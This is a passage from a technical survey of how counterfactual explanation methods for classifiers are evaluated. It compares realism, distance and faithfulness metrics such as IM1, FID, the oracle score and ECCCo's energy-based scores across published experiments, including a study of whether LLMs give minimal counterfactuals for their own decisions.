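Van Looveren and Klaise illustrate the scores with an image of a 5. A search without their new method, Proto, produced an image that the model labelled 3 but that still looked like a 5. Its IM1 was 1.81 and its IM2 was 0.15. Proto turned the 5 into a recognisable 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. Both scores were correctly lower for the 6, although the autoencoder for 5s reconstructed it slightly better than the autoencoder for 6s did.

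IM1 and IM2 can both give an unrealistic image a good score. IM1 is a ratio of two errors, so errors of 100 and 100 give the same score as errors of 5 and 5. A junk image that neither autoencoder can restore may therefore score about 1, much like the good 6. IM2 compares the two restored images with each other but not with the counterfactual. If both autoencoders turned a picture of a shoe into the same blurred 8, IM2 would be 0, the best possible score.

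Schut and colleagues tested IM1 and IM2 before comparing explanation methods. They trained the autoencoders on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They used real MNIST digits from the target class as perfect counterfactuals and random images from EMNIST, a related collection that includes handwritten letters, as bad ones. IM1 differed between the two groups at the 5% significance level but IM2 did not, so the researchers dropped IM2. A larger sample might have revealed a difference in IM2, but a useful realism score should separate these two groups easily, as IM1 did.

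### Scores that bring in another network

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, carried out the most detailed test. They had noticed that tiny, adversarial-looking changes to images often got good scores. They examined IM1, IM2 and the Fréchet Inception Distance, and proposed two new metrics, the oracle score and the Label Variation Score.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a standard score for image generators. It compares two sets of images through Inception V3, an image-recognition network that converts each image into a list of features. FID fits a Gaussian to the features of each set and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are:

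$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\right)$$

where μ is the mean of each set, Σ is its covariance matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the counterfactuals have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, FID is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25.

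FID avoids comparing raw pixels and accounts for the variety in a set. Suppose we apply the formula directly to income and savings in the loan example, with the whole population as the reference set. A method that gives everyone B, the average applicant, scores 2 because its counterfactuals have no variety, while a method that returns every application unchanged scores a perfect 0. A low FID is therefore meaningful only if the explanation method has made a real change. The network's features must also reflect what matters in the image.

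Later papers have tried to correct these weaknesses. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) splits the images as described earlier, but unchanged images would still score well because they are real. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which explains the decisions of deepfake detectors, treats neither a very low nor a very high FID as good, because a very low FID means the image was not edited and a very high one means it was ruined. It varies each method's editing strength, plots success in changing the decision against FID, and compares the whole curves. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that standard FID can miss adversarial changes, so it also computes FID with features from a network that is robust to them.

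The oracle score is the share of counterfactuals that a second classifier, the "oracle", puts in the same class as the model being explained. It is meant to catch adversarial examples, because it assumes that a change that exploits one model's quirks will not affect another model's prediction. It also assumes that both models should rely on the same features. If a model diagnoses a disease from a hospital's watermark on the scan, a counterfactual that removes the watermark would be an excellent explanation, but an oracle that ignores watermarks would not change its prediction, so the score would count the counterfactual as a failure.

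The Label Variation Score suits datasets in which each image has several labels, such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". Researchers train a separate classifier for each label and use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare its predictions for the original image and the counterfactual. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. If the probability of a smile falls from 90% to 70%, the divergence is 0.05, and if it falls to 10%, the divergence is 0.53. The score for a label is the average divergence over all images.

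Scoring each labelled attribute separately shows which attributes changed, whereas the oracle score only shows whether the counterfactual is convincing as a member of the target class. A counterfactual that adds make-up should have a high score for make-up and a low one for smiling. Someone still has to decide which labels may change, since adding make-up can reasonably add lipstick too. Changes to attributes without a label go undetected.

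### Three methods on digits and faces

Hvilshøj and colleagues applied the metrics to three explanation methods to test the metrics, not to find the best method. The gradient method is Wachter's search with an L1 penalty, and the prototype method is Van Looveren and Klaise's. Hvilshøj and colleagues' own generative method uses a single invertible network both to classify images and to generate counterfactuals. It therefore explains a different model from the other two, so some of the differences in the results may come from the models.

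The table gives their results for valid counterfactuals. "Distance" is the L1 distance plus the Euclidean distance. FID uses features from a small classifier instead of Inception V3, because the images are too small for that network. Lower is better in every column except the last.

| Dataset | Method | Distance | IM1 | IM2 × 100 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 11.60 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
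| FakeMNIST | Prototype | 47.38 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
| FakeMNIST | Generative | 6.81 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 100.0% |
| MNIST | Gradient | 16.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.2 | 73.4% |
| MNIST | Prototype | 42.76 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.4 | 37.7% |
| MNIST | Generative | 99.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.7 | 93.1% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 147.04 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| CelebA-HQ | Prototype | 344.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
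| CelebA-HQ | Generative | 684.26 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

FakeMNIST is built so that the correct change is known. Each MNIST image gets a random new label, and a dot in the top-left corner marks it, so the digit in the picture is irrelevant to the label. A good counterfactual moves the dot and leaves the digit unchanged. The generative method did this, and its Label Variation Score was high for the new label and zero for the digit. The other two methods also altered the digit.

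The generative method ranked first on FakeMNIST by every metric in the table. The prototype method ranked second by IM1, and the gradient method ranked second by the other four metrics. The planted rule describes the data but may not describe the model. If a classifier had accidentally become sensitive to some of the digit's pixels, a counterfactual that changed those pixels would be faithful to the classifier.

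On MNIST itself, the researchers judged by eye that only the generative method produced convincing digits. But the gradient method had by far the smallest distance, 16.07 against 99.17, because turning one digit into another requires changing many pixels. It also had a better FID, possibly because its changes were too small to affect the features much, which would leave the counterfactuals close to the real images they started from. The generative method scored better on IM1, IM2 and the oracle score.

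On CelebA-HQ, a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces, the counterfactuals had to add or remove make-up. The generative method scored best on FID but worst on IM1 and IM2. The differences in IM1 and IM2 were tiny, perhaps because an autoencoder for faces with make-up reconstructs faces without it almost equally well. IM1 and IM2 therefore worked on MNIST but failed on the faces, and FID did the opposite. Only the oracle score ranked the generative method first on all three datasets.

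The oracle's success is weaker evidence because the same researchers proposed the score, developed the winning method and judged the images. The oracle also accepted 73% of the gradient method's counterfactuals on MNIST and 83% on the faces, though the researchers considered that method's changes unrealistic. This casts doubt on the assumption that adversarial-looking changes fool only one model. For the gradient and prototype methods, the oracle differed from the explained model only in its random starting weights, so the two models may have shared weaknesses. An oracle with a different architecture would have been a stricter test.

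The Label Variation Score also gave sensible results on the faces. The generative method strongly affected the labels for make-up, lipstick and attractiveness, but only slightly affected those for smiling and high cheekbones. The prototype method affected all of these labels less, as we would expect if its changes exploit one model's quirks.

### Single images and pixel scales

Averages can hide strange scores for single images. Hvilshøj and colleagues show a 7 with two counterfactuals meant to be 9s. One still looks like a 7, yet its distance is about a tenth of that for the other, which looks like a 9. In another example, a 1 was changed into a 7 and into a 0. The two counterfactuals looked about equally realistic, but the IM1 of the 7 was half that of the 0. The researchers suggest that a digit with more white pixels produces a larger restoration error. IM1 is therefore safer for comparing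 averages than for judging single counterfactuals.

In the most striking failure, an almost black image got a better (lower) IM2 than a readable 8. Autoencoders can easily reconstruct an empty image, so their two outputs hardly differ. The researchers confirmed that darkening images generally lowers their IM2. An explanation method could therefore improve its score by erasing the digit.

The scores also depend on how researchers scale the pixels. Hvilshøj and colleagues evaluated the same MNIST counterfactuals twice, once with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and once with values from 0 to 1, and retrained the evaluation networks each time. The generative method's IM2 (times 100) rose from 0.17 to 1.47. Comparing the 1.47 with the prototype method's 0.53 on the first scale would wrongly suggest that the prototype method was better.

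Part of the increase comes from IM2's formula, which divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. A black pixel adds 0.5 to this sum on the first scale and 0 on the second. MNIST images are mostly black, so the sum is several times smaller on the second scale and IM2 is correspondingly larger. The rest of the increase must come from the retrained autoencoders.

The gradient method's oracle score also fell between the two scales, from 73% to 48%, although the images and the explained model's decisions were the same. Each metric's best-scoring method was still the same on both scales, and the rankings by IM1, IM2 and oracle score also held when the researchers repeated the evaluation with ten sets of newly initialised networks. Scores are therefore comparable within an experiment but not between papers that use different scales or evaluation networks.

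### Models with a known shortcut

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have focused too much on image quality and small changes. They consider a counterfactual that reveals what the model uses more valuable than a better-looking one that doesn't. To test this, they created models with known shortcuts.

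One dataset shows a square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, but in the training data the background's brightness is correlated with it. The background covers more of the image, so the model learned to rely on it instead. A good counterfactual for this model must therefore change the background, even though this would be wrong for a model that had learned the intended rule.

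Their version of the oracle score, called the non-adversarial rate, avoids penalising such a counterfactual. They train the second classifier to imitate the explained model from different starting weights, so it should learn the same shortcut but not the same accidental quirks. As a practical test, a simulated user who knows the true rule looks at the counterfactuals and corrects the training data. They then retrain the model and measure what share of its errors has disappeared.

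| Method | Valid counterfactuals | Non-adversarial rate | Sparsity score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Visual Counterfactual Explanations | 3.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 87.9% | −3.3% |
| Bender and colleagues' method | 100.0% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 93.4% |

The first method (unrelated to the *ACE* mentioned earlier) has the best non-adversarial rate and sparsity score, but its counterfactuals did not help correct the model at all. Both scores cover only valid counterfactuals, and the method produced a valid one for just 3.4% of the images. Bender and colleagues report validity alongside the other scores, so the problem is easy to spot. Their own method searches with an imitation of the explained model, so a check that uses another imitation probably favours it. The share of errors removed is better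 evidence, although the user was simulated.

The non-adversarial rate is still in use. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses it as a stand-in for three conditions on a faithful counterfactual that nobody can check directly for images. The counterfactual must be a realistic image, its neighbours must also receive the target class, and it must differ from the original in the direction that matters most to the model.

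### When the smallest valid change is known

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether the counterfactuals that large language models write for their own decisions are minimal. They designed three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could ask a model about every one: predicting income from age and education (1,920 combinations), a house's price from its size and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600), and heart disease from four facts about a patient (1,936). They could then use the recorded decisions to look up the nearest input that led to the other decision.

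Excess distance is the Gower distance from the original input to the model's counterfactual, minus the distance to the nearest valid one. If a house has 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the nearest change that alters the decision is another 1,000 square feet, that change has a Gower distance of 0.03. If the model proposes the largest house allowed, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.64 and the excess is 0.62 (calculated before rounding). OpenAI's o3 proposed this largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to raise the price.

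The researchers asked seven models first for a counterfactual, and then for one that made the smallest possible change. These are the results for o3, the most capable of the seven.

| Task | Valid, plain request | Excess distance, plain request | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
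| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

With the plain request, o3's counterfactuals were always valid but went far beyond the decision boundary. When o3 was asked for the smallest change, most of its counterfactuals did not reach the boundary. The other models showed the same pattern. Averaged over all models and tasks, 2.9% of counterfactuals were exactly minimal after the plain request and 14.9% after the request for the smallest change.

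The low excess distances in the last column are less impressive than they look, because they cover only valid counterfactuals. Suppose a model always changed a house's size by 500 square feet, the smallest step available. Most of its counterfactuals would be invalid, but each valid one would be minimal, so its excess distance would be 0 even if its choice of counterfactual did not depend on its decision boundary. Like the non-adversarial rate, excess distance means little without the share of valid counterfactuals.

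Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failures. Rewording the request in 20 ways made little difference, and the pattern also held under L1 distance weighted by the MAD. The reasoning models picked the closest of four inputs at least 98% of the time, so they could compare distances. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of the invalid counterfactuals on the income task remained invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question, so an unstable boundary was not the main cause. None of the 30 DeepSeek-R1 70B reasoning traces that the researchers read included an attempt to predict the model's own decisions. Explicitly instructing the model to make such predictions raised the validity of its counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%.

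These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones. The measurement is still valuable because it checks true minimality instead of distance. It is practical only for small problems, because ten features with ten values each would require ten billion predictions.

When inputs are free text, they can't all be listed in this way. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked each of ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that its own classification of them would change. They measured how much of the text stayed the same but don't claim that the edits were the smallest possible. Validity rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, whereas Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance.

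They found that when the models first had to identify the key words behind a decision, the models' edits became smaller and matched the words that human annotators had marked more closely, but fewer of the edits changed the decision. Someone who looked only at closeness and agreement with people would have concluded that the explanations had improved.

### Obvious cases and close ones

Most of these tests use large differences, such as digits against letters or a readable 8 against a black square. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a metric, but passing it does not show that the metric can rank two fairly good counterfactuals. On MNIST, IM1 separated the generative method from the other two by 0.11, and the difference was easy to see. That result doesn't show whether a gap of 0.01 between two competent methods means anything.

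In the loan example, the test becomes much harder when the bad counterfactuals are altered less. Suppose we take 100 real applicants as good counterfactuals and create bad ones by raising the savings of another 100 by three standard deviations. The altered applicants' average NLL is about 12.5 higher, with a standard error of 0.5, so NLL passes the test easily. If we raise savings by only 0.3 standard deviations, the expected difference is 0.125 and the standard error is 0.15, so NLL would often rank the two groups in the wrong order, even with an exact density model.

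A better design is to damage good explanations in steps. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, though for explanations that describe how each feature affects a model's predictions, not for counterfactuals. Their own metric, which measures how well the explanation alone can reproduce the model's predictions, fell steadily as they added more noise to the explanations. They also tested five established metrics. Damaged explanations scored better than intact ones on complexity and sparseness, and infidelity failed when they shuffled an explanation's values.

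Researchers could test realism scores for counterfactuals the same way, by starting with real members of the target class and gradually weakening the correlations between their features. This would show the smallest fault each metric can detect, but not how to weigh one fault against another, such as a slightly odd combination of features against a slightly larger change, because no one knows in advance which of those counterfactuals is better.

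## Comparisons of explanation methods on the same data

When researchers run several explanation methods on the same inputs and the same model, the method that makes the smallest changes is seldom the one that produces the most realistic counterfactuals. Comparing the methods therefore means weighing larger changes against less realism.

### Small changes or realistic ones

Schut and colleagues based their explanation method on an adversarial attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which changes one feature at a time, choosing the one that most influences the model's output. Their version runs a similar search on an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, and stops when the ensemble gives the target class a high probability. The networks tend to disagree about inputs unlike their training data, so a confident ensemble suggests that the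 input is realistic.

They compared their method with JSMA itself and with Proto, Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. The table shows the average L1 distance and IM1, the ratio of autoencoder errors, for 100 test inputs. Lower values are better for both.

| Dataset | Method | L1 distance | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | JSMA | 14.4 | 1.11 |
| MNIST digits | Proto | 47.7 | 1.12 |
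| MNIST digits | Ensemble search | 38.3 | 0.98 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| Breast cancer | Proto | 1.27 | 2.81 |
| Breast cancer | Ensemble search | 2.57 | 0.89 |
| Boston housing | JSMA | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| Boston housing | Proto | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Boston housing | Ensemble search | 1.47 | 0.85 |

Neither L1 distance nor IM1 is enough to rank the methods on its own. JSMA has the best L1 distance, but the researchers consider its images unrealistic and included it partly to show how small the changes could be. The ensemble search has the best IM1, but a method that ignored the original digit and returned a real image of the target class would probably score well too. On MNIST, the ensemble search lowers IM1 by 0.13 and increases L1 distance by 23.9, and neither metric shows whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

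A Pareto front narrows the choice of method without weighting the metrics against each other. One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and the front consists of the methods that no other method dominates. JSMA dominates Proto on all three datasets, so the front is always JSMA and the ensemble search. Some of the margins are tiny. On MNIST, the IM1 of JSMA and Proto differs by 0.01, while Proto's IM1 had a standard deviation of 0.06 between runs. Proto also had a harder task than in its original paper, because Schut and colleagues chose the target class at random instead of accepting any new class.

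The method with the smallest L1 distance is always on the Pareto front, even if it is an adversarial attack. In the loan example, A, B and C are all on the front for L1 distance and NLL, because the two metrics rank them in opposite orders.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a way to choose one counterfactual from the front. Several explanation methods generate counterfactuals, and a filter removes the dominated ones. The ideal point method then picks the remaining counterfactual closest to the ideal point, which combines the best value found on each metric. For the loan applicant, the ideal point has an L1 distance of 1.00 and an NLL of 1.33. If both metrics are rescaled to run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), A and B are each at distance 1 from the ideal point and C is at 0.58, so the method picks C.

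The rescaling builds in an unstated preference by giving the whole difference in L1 distance between A and B the same weight as the whole difference in NLL. When the front has only two options, as in the comparison by Schut and colleagues, the method can't choose between them, because each is best on one metric and worst on the other.

### What a shared benchmark can settle

A larger comparison shows how much a front can remove. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, present PPCEF, a method that searches for a close counterfactual in a dense part of the target class. It minimises

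$$d(x,x')+\lambda\big(\ell_v(x')+\max(\delta-p(x'\mid y'),\,0)\big)$$

where ℓ_v is a penalty for missing the target class y′, p is the density of that class according to a normalizing flow, and δ is the median density of the training data. Once the density exceeds δ, the last term is zero. These are the results on data about law students, with logistic regression as the model being explained. Every counterfactual was valid.

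| Method | L1 distance | Log density | On the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artelt and Hammer | 0.20 | 0.54 | yes |
| Proto | 0.23 | 1.08 | yes |
| CEM | 0.33 | −0.56 | no |
| PPCEF | 0.37 | 2.05 | yes |
| Wachter | 0.45 | −0.29 | no |
| Case-based | 0.61 | 1.28 | no |

Three of the six methods are never the best choice, however one weighs distance against density. Among the other three, higher density comes with greater distance. Each row also shows only one setting of a method. When Wielopolski and colleagues raised λ from 2 to 1,000 on the same data, PPCEF's average L1 distance rose from 0.28 to 0.38 and its log density from 1.88 to 2.09. A fair comparison would show each method's whole range of settings.

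The evaluation measures density with the same flow that PPCEF uses in its objective, so the density column is circular, as described earlier. Another metric is the share of counterfactuals with a density above δ. PPCEF scores 100% on the law data, which its objective nearly guarantees. Artelt and Hammer's method also enforces a minimum density, but it uses a Gaussian mixture, and only 40% of its counterfactuals exceed δ under the flow. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, 8% do.

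Scores that PPCEF does not optimise provide a better check. On the law data, PPCEF also has the best isolation forest score and a Local Outlier Factor (LOF) of 1.03, the closest to 1, so its advantage there is not just an artefact of the flow. On HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, the scores conflict. PPCEF has a higher log density than the case-based method (32.4 against 28.0), but its average LOF is about 65 million, against 1.10. Values that large probably come from identical records in the data. If a counterfactual's neighbours have exact copies, the distances around them are zero and their local density is practically infinite.

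*CEL* is a broader benchmark, with 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and 5 for regression. All methods explain the same trained models, with the same data splits and preprocessing. This removes many of the differences that make figures from separate papers hard to compare. The benchmark reports its form of Euclidean distance and the log-likelihood under a masked autoregressive flow, a type of normalizing flow. The flow is trained on data labelled with the predictions of the model being explained.

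No method was best on every measure. Among those that explain single decisions, CADEX made the smallest changes, followed by PPCEF and CCHVAE. Counterfactuals from PPCEF and CCHVAE had high likelihoods, while DiCE changed the fewest features. SACE, which builds counterfactuals from earlier cases, produced ones much further from the original inputs. Wachter's search ranked first overall on the regression datasets, where it was compared with only one other method.

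PPCEF's likelihood again calls for caution, because the method optimises density under a masked autoregressive flow, the same type of model that *CEL* uses for scoring, and two of the benchmark's authors also developed PPCEF. The result may still be right, particularly as PPCEF also did well on distance. CCHVAE's high likelihood is stronger evidence of realism because that method uses a different kind of model, a variational autoencoder, to keep its counterfactuals realistic.

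Even on the same dataset, realism scores are comparable only if they come from the same density model. *PAR* (2026), which presents a fast method for producing advice, reports low NLLs for its own counterfactuals, but it computes them on binned features and computes the NLLs of competing methods on the raw features. If a feature is divided into ten bins that hold equal shares of the data, every value has an NLL of 2.30, compared with 0.69 for two such bins. Coarser bins would therefore improve the score without changing the advice much.

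### Realism scores that disagree

*Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) compares realism scores as well as explanation methods. The researchers ran five methods on nine neural networks, six trained on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, and tried to change 100 images into every other class. Two of the methods, versions of Wachter's search and Proto, came from the software library Alibi. The other three, Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE, search among images that a GAN can generate. PIECE identifies features of the original image that would be unusual in the target class and changes them.

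One of their realism scores is the average structural similarity between a counterfactual and real images of the target class. They call it "implausibility", after an earlier distance-based score, but here a higher value means the counterfactual is more realistic.

Another is Moran's I, which geographers use to measure whether nearby places have similar values. For an image with n pixels,

$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

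where x̄ is the average pixel value, w_ij is 1 if pixels i and j touch (including at a corner) and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the w_ij. Values near 1 mean that neighbouring pixels are alike, values near 0 mean a random pattern, and −1 means that they alternate. In a single row of four pixels with values 1, 1, 0, 0, Moran's I is 0.33. For 1, 0, 1, 0 it is −1.

Kareem and colleagues propose using Moran's I to filter out images with an implausible structure. In their example, an original 7 scores 0.72, and the image Proto generated to change it into a 3 scores 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner. The formula does not include the target class, so an unchanged 7 would pass the filter even when the target is a 3. Moran's I is therefore more useful for rejecting bad images than for ranking good ones.

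The averages for MNIST cover only counterfactuals that reached the target class.

| Method | Success rate | Euclidean distance | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity (higher is better) | Moran's I (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 15.70 | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 15.84 | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 27% | 15.49 | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Wachter | 61% | 5.42 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
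| Proto | 67% | 23.71 | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Proto has the best IM1 but the worst similarity and Moran's I. Its objective includes an autoencoder's error, which may improve its IM1, since IM1 is also calculated from autoencoder errors. Schut and colleagues had ranked Proto last on IM1 with almost the same value, 1.12, so its rank changed because of the methods it was compared with. The IM1 averages of the three GAN-based methods have standard deviations of about 10. Since IM1 can't be negative, a few extreme images must account for much of those averages.

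Kareem and colleagues then used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the scores agree on which counterfactuals are more realistic. The correlation is 1 when two scores rank the counterfactuals in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Realistic images should have a low IM1 and a high similarity, so perfect agreement between these two scores would give −1. The correlation was 0.014 on MNIST, which has the wrong sign, and −0.066 on CIFAR-10, which has the right sign but is close to zero. With 22,877 MNIST counterfactuals, even 0.014 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so significance means little here.

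Moran's I and similarity should both be high for a realistic image, so a positive correlation means agreement. The correlations were 0.262 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10. If the scores were normally distributed, they would rank two random counterfactuals in the same order about 59% of the time on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50% by chance. Even this may overstate the agreement, because Proto's images form a separate cluster with low values on both scores, and Kareem and colleagues found no sign that the agreement extends to the other methods.

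Another weakness of the comparison is that the methods were not always explaining the same model. The Alibi methods needed networks built in different software from the others, so the researchers usually had to train each network twice. On CIFAR-10, the two versions differed in accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points.

These results show that the realism scores are not interchangeable, but they don't show which score is right. Adding more methods or datasets would not settle that, because ranking methods by a metric assumes that the metric measures quality. If IM1 is a poor measure of realism, a ranking by IM1 on 18 datasets can be very reliable and still be a poor guide to which methods produce realistic counterfactuals. Agreement between two scores would not be enough either, because they could share a fault. Validating a metric takes outside evidence, such as counterfactuals of known quality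 or people's judgements.

### Averages that leave out failures

PIECE's good scores in the MNIST table cover only the 27% of attempts in which it reached the target class. It succeeded in 57% of attempts to turn a 4 into a similar-looking 9 but in only 9% of attempts to turn a 7 into a 6, so its averages give extra weight to the easy changes.

Averaging L1 distance over only the successful explanations can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of 100 inputs are easy to explain and half are hard. One method always succeeds, with a distance of 1.0 on the easy inputs and 3.0 on the hard ones, so its average is 2.0. Another succeeds on all the easy inputs but only five of the hard ones, and its changes are 20% larger wherever it succeeds. Its average is (50 × 1.2 + 5 × 3.6)/55 = 1.42, which looks much better.

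Comparing the two methods only on the 55 inputs where both succeeded restores the right order, with averages of 1.18 and 1.42. But this leaves out most of the hard inputs, and if one method rarely succeeds, almost no inputs may remain. A comparison therefore needs to include the success rate next to the averages, along with the rule for counting a success. If PIECE needed to reach only one of the nine possible targets for each image, its success rate on MNIST would be 79%. Time limits also affect the success rate. Kareem and colleagues attribute some failures to searches that ran out of time and others to restrictive settings or errors in the code.

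In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) measured how dissimilar counterfactual digits for a small image network, LeNet-5, were to real digits of the target class. The method of Schut and colleagues had the lowest average dissimilarity, 0.289, when only valid counterfactuals counted, but only about 1% of its attempts were valid. Over all attempts, its average was 0.34, the same as for Wachter's search. The method was also at a disadvantage in this test because it relies on a model that estimates its own uncertainty well, and LeNet-5 was a single ordinary network.

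*CEL* reports a similar case among methods that give one explanation to a whole group of people. T-CREx produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals than GLANCE on average, but it rarely succeeded. The benchmark also reports the low success rate, so readers can discount the good averages.

### Realistic counterfactuals can hide what a model has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues make a more basic objection to ranking methods by realism. Many methods get realistic counterfactuals from a second model that has learned what the data looks like. REVISE, for example, searches among the outputs of a variational autoencoder. If it produces a convincing image of a 7, the realism may come from the autoencoder, and the classifier may have learned little about what a 7 looks like.

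Three methods each turn the same image of a 9 into one that a simple digit classifier, which is more than 90% accurate, labels 7 with high confidence. Wachter's search produces an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, Schut and colleagues' method produces one that looks like an adversarial example, and REVISE produces one that looks like a real 7. All three are valid, so validity cannot show which one best represents the classifier. Someone who saw only the REVISE image might conclude that the classifier had learned the shape of a 7, although it also labels the other two images 7 with high confidence.

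Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two requirements. A plausible counterfactual should look like a draw from the real data in the target class. A faithful one should look like a draw from the target class as the model has learned it. To approximate such draws, they treat minus the model's raw score (logit) for the target class as an energy E, start from a random input, and repeat the step

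$$x_{j+1}=x_j-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\nabla_x E(x_j)+\epsilon\, r_j$$

where ε sets the step size and r_j is random noise. Each step moves the input towards a higher score for the target class, with some randomness so that the results vary. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to inputs generated this way. Implausibility is the average distance to real examples of the target class.

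Their own method, ECCCo, uses no second model of the data. It searches for a counterfactual that has the target class, stays close to the original and has low energy. It also penalizes inputs that the model could plausibly assign to other classes. A variant, ECCCo+, limits the search to the main directions of variation in the data.

The most informative experiment tests explanations of two types of model trained on Californian housing data: an ensemble of ordinary neural networks, which is 88% accurate, and an ensemble of joint energy models, which is 86% accurate. Joint energy models learn to generate realistic inputs as well as to classify them. The table covers valid counterfactuals, and lower values are better throughout.

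| Method | Implausibility, ordinary | Implausibility, joint energy | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 3.96 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 0.69 | 3.69 | 1.40 |
| ECCCo+ | 1.20 | 0.60 | 3.88 | 1.28 |
| Wachter | 1.13 | 0.99 | 4.04 | 1.71 |

REVISE's counterfactuals are equally realistic for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, so their realism doesn't show that the models differ. ECCCo's counterfactuals are nearly three times as far from real data for the ordinary networks as for the joint energy models. A benchmark that ranked methods by realism would put ECCCo last for the ordinary networks, even though its poor score may usefully reveal how those networks differ from the joint energy models.

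The evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker. Its unfaithfulness for the ordinary networks is only 7% lower than REVISE's, and for the joint energy models the two are nearly equal. With LeNet-5 on MNIST, all the methods score between 0.248 and 0.250. ECCCo also minimises the energy used to generate the inputs for the unfaithfulness score, so the comparison favours it.

Energy also may not capture what a classifier has learned. A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same positive amount to every class's logit at some input lowers the energy there without changing any predictions. Two models that always make the same decisions can therefore get different unfaithfulness scores. In the loan example, if the logit for approval is the applicant's income, the energy falls without limit as income rises, and the most typical approved applicant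 would have an infinite income. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way unless an extra penalty restrains it. Their unfaithfulness score also requires gradients, so it cannot be used to evaluate explanations of decision trees.

The basic objection doesn't depend on this score, and Bender and colleagues make a related one about images. Most leading methods use a generative model to keep the counterfactual realistic, but don't check that the classifier responds robustly to the change. Even among realistic images, a search can exploit a small local quirk of the classifier. In their experiment with the planted background shortcut, the researchers could test faithfulness without using energy because they knew what the model relied on.

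*Counterfactual Training* tries to remove the conflict by changing the model. During training, it penalises the model when its faithful counterfactuals differ from real data. If this works, the counterfactuals become realistic because the model has learned more realistic classes, with fewer flaws that a second model could hide.

### When realism matters more

The objection is strongest when the explanation is for someone inspecting the model. An engineer looking for faults needs to know that the model would approve an absurd application, but this is useless to the applicant. Altmeyer, in *ECCCos from the Black Box* (2023), an early draft of the same work, accepts that relying on a second model need not be a problem when the aim is to help people change a decision. The advice must still be valid for the model that decides, and it should also describe a situation someone could be in.

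Wielopolski and colleagues add that people are unlikely to trust a counterfactual that combines features in a way no real example does. This is a reason to want realistic explanations even when nobody will act on them, although trust is desirable only if the model is trustworthy.

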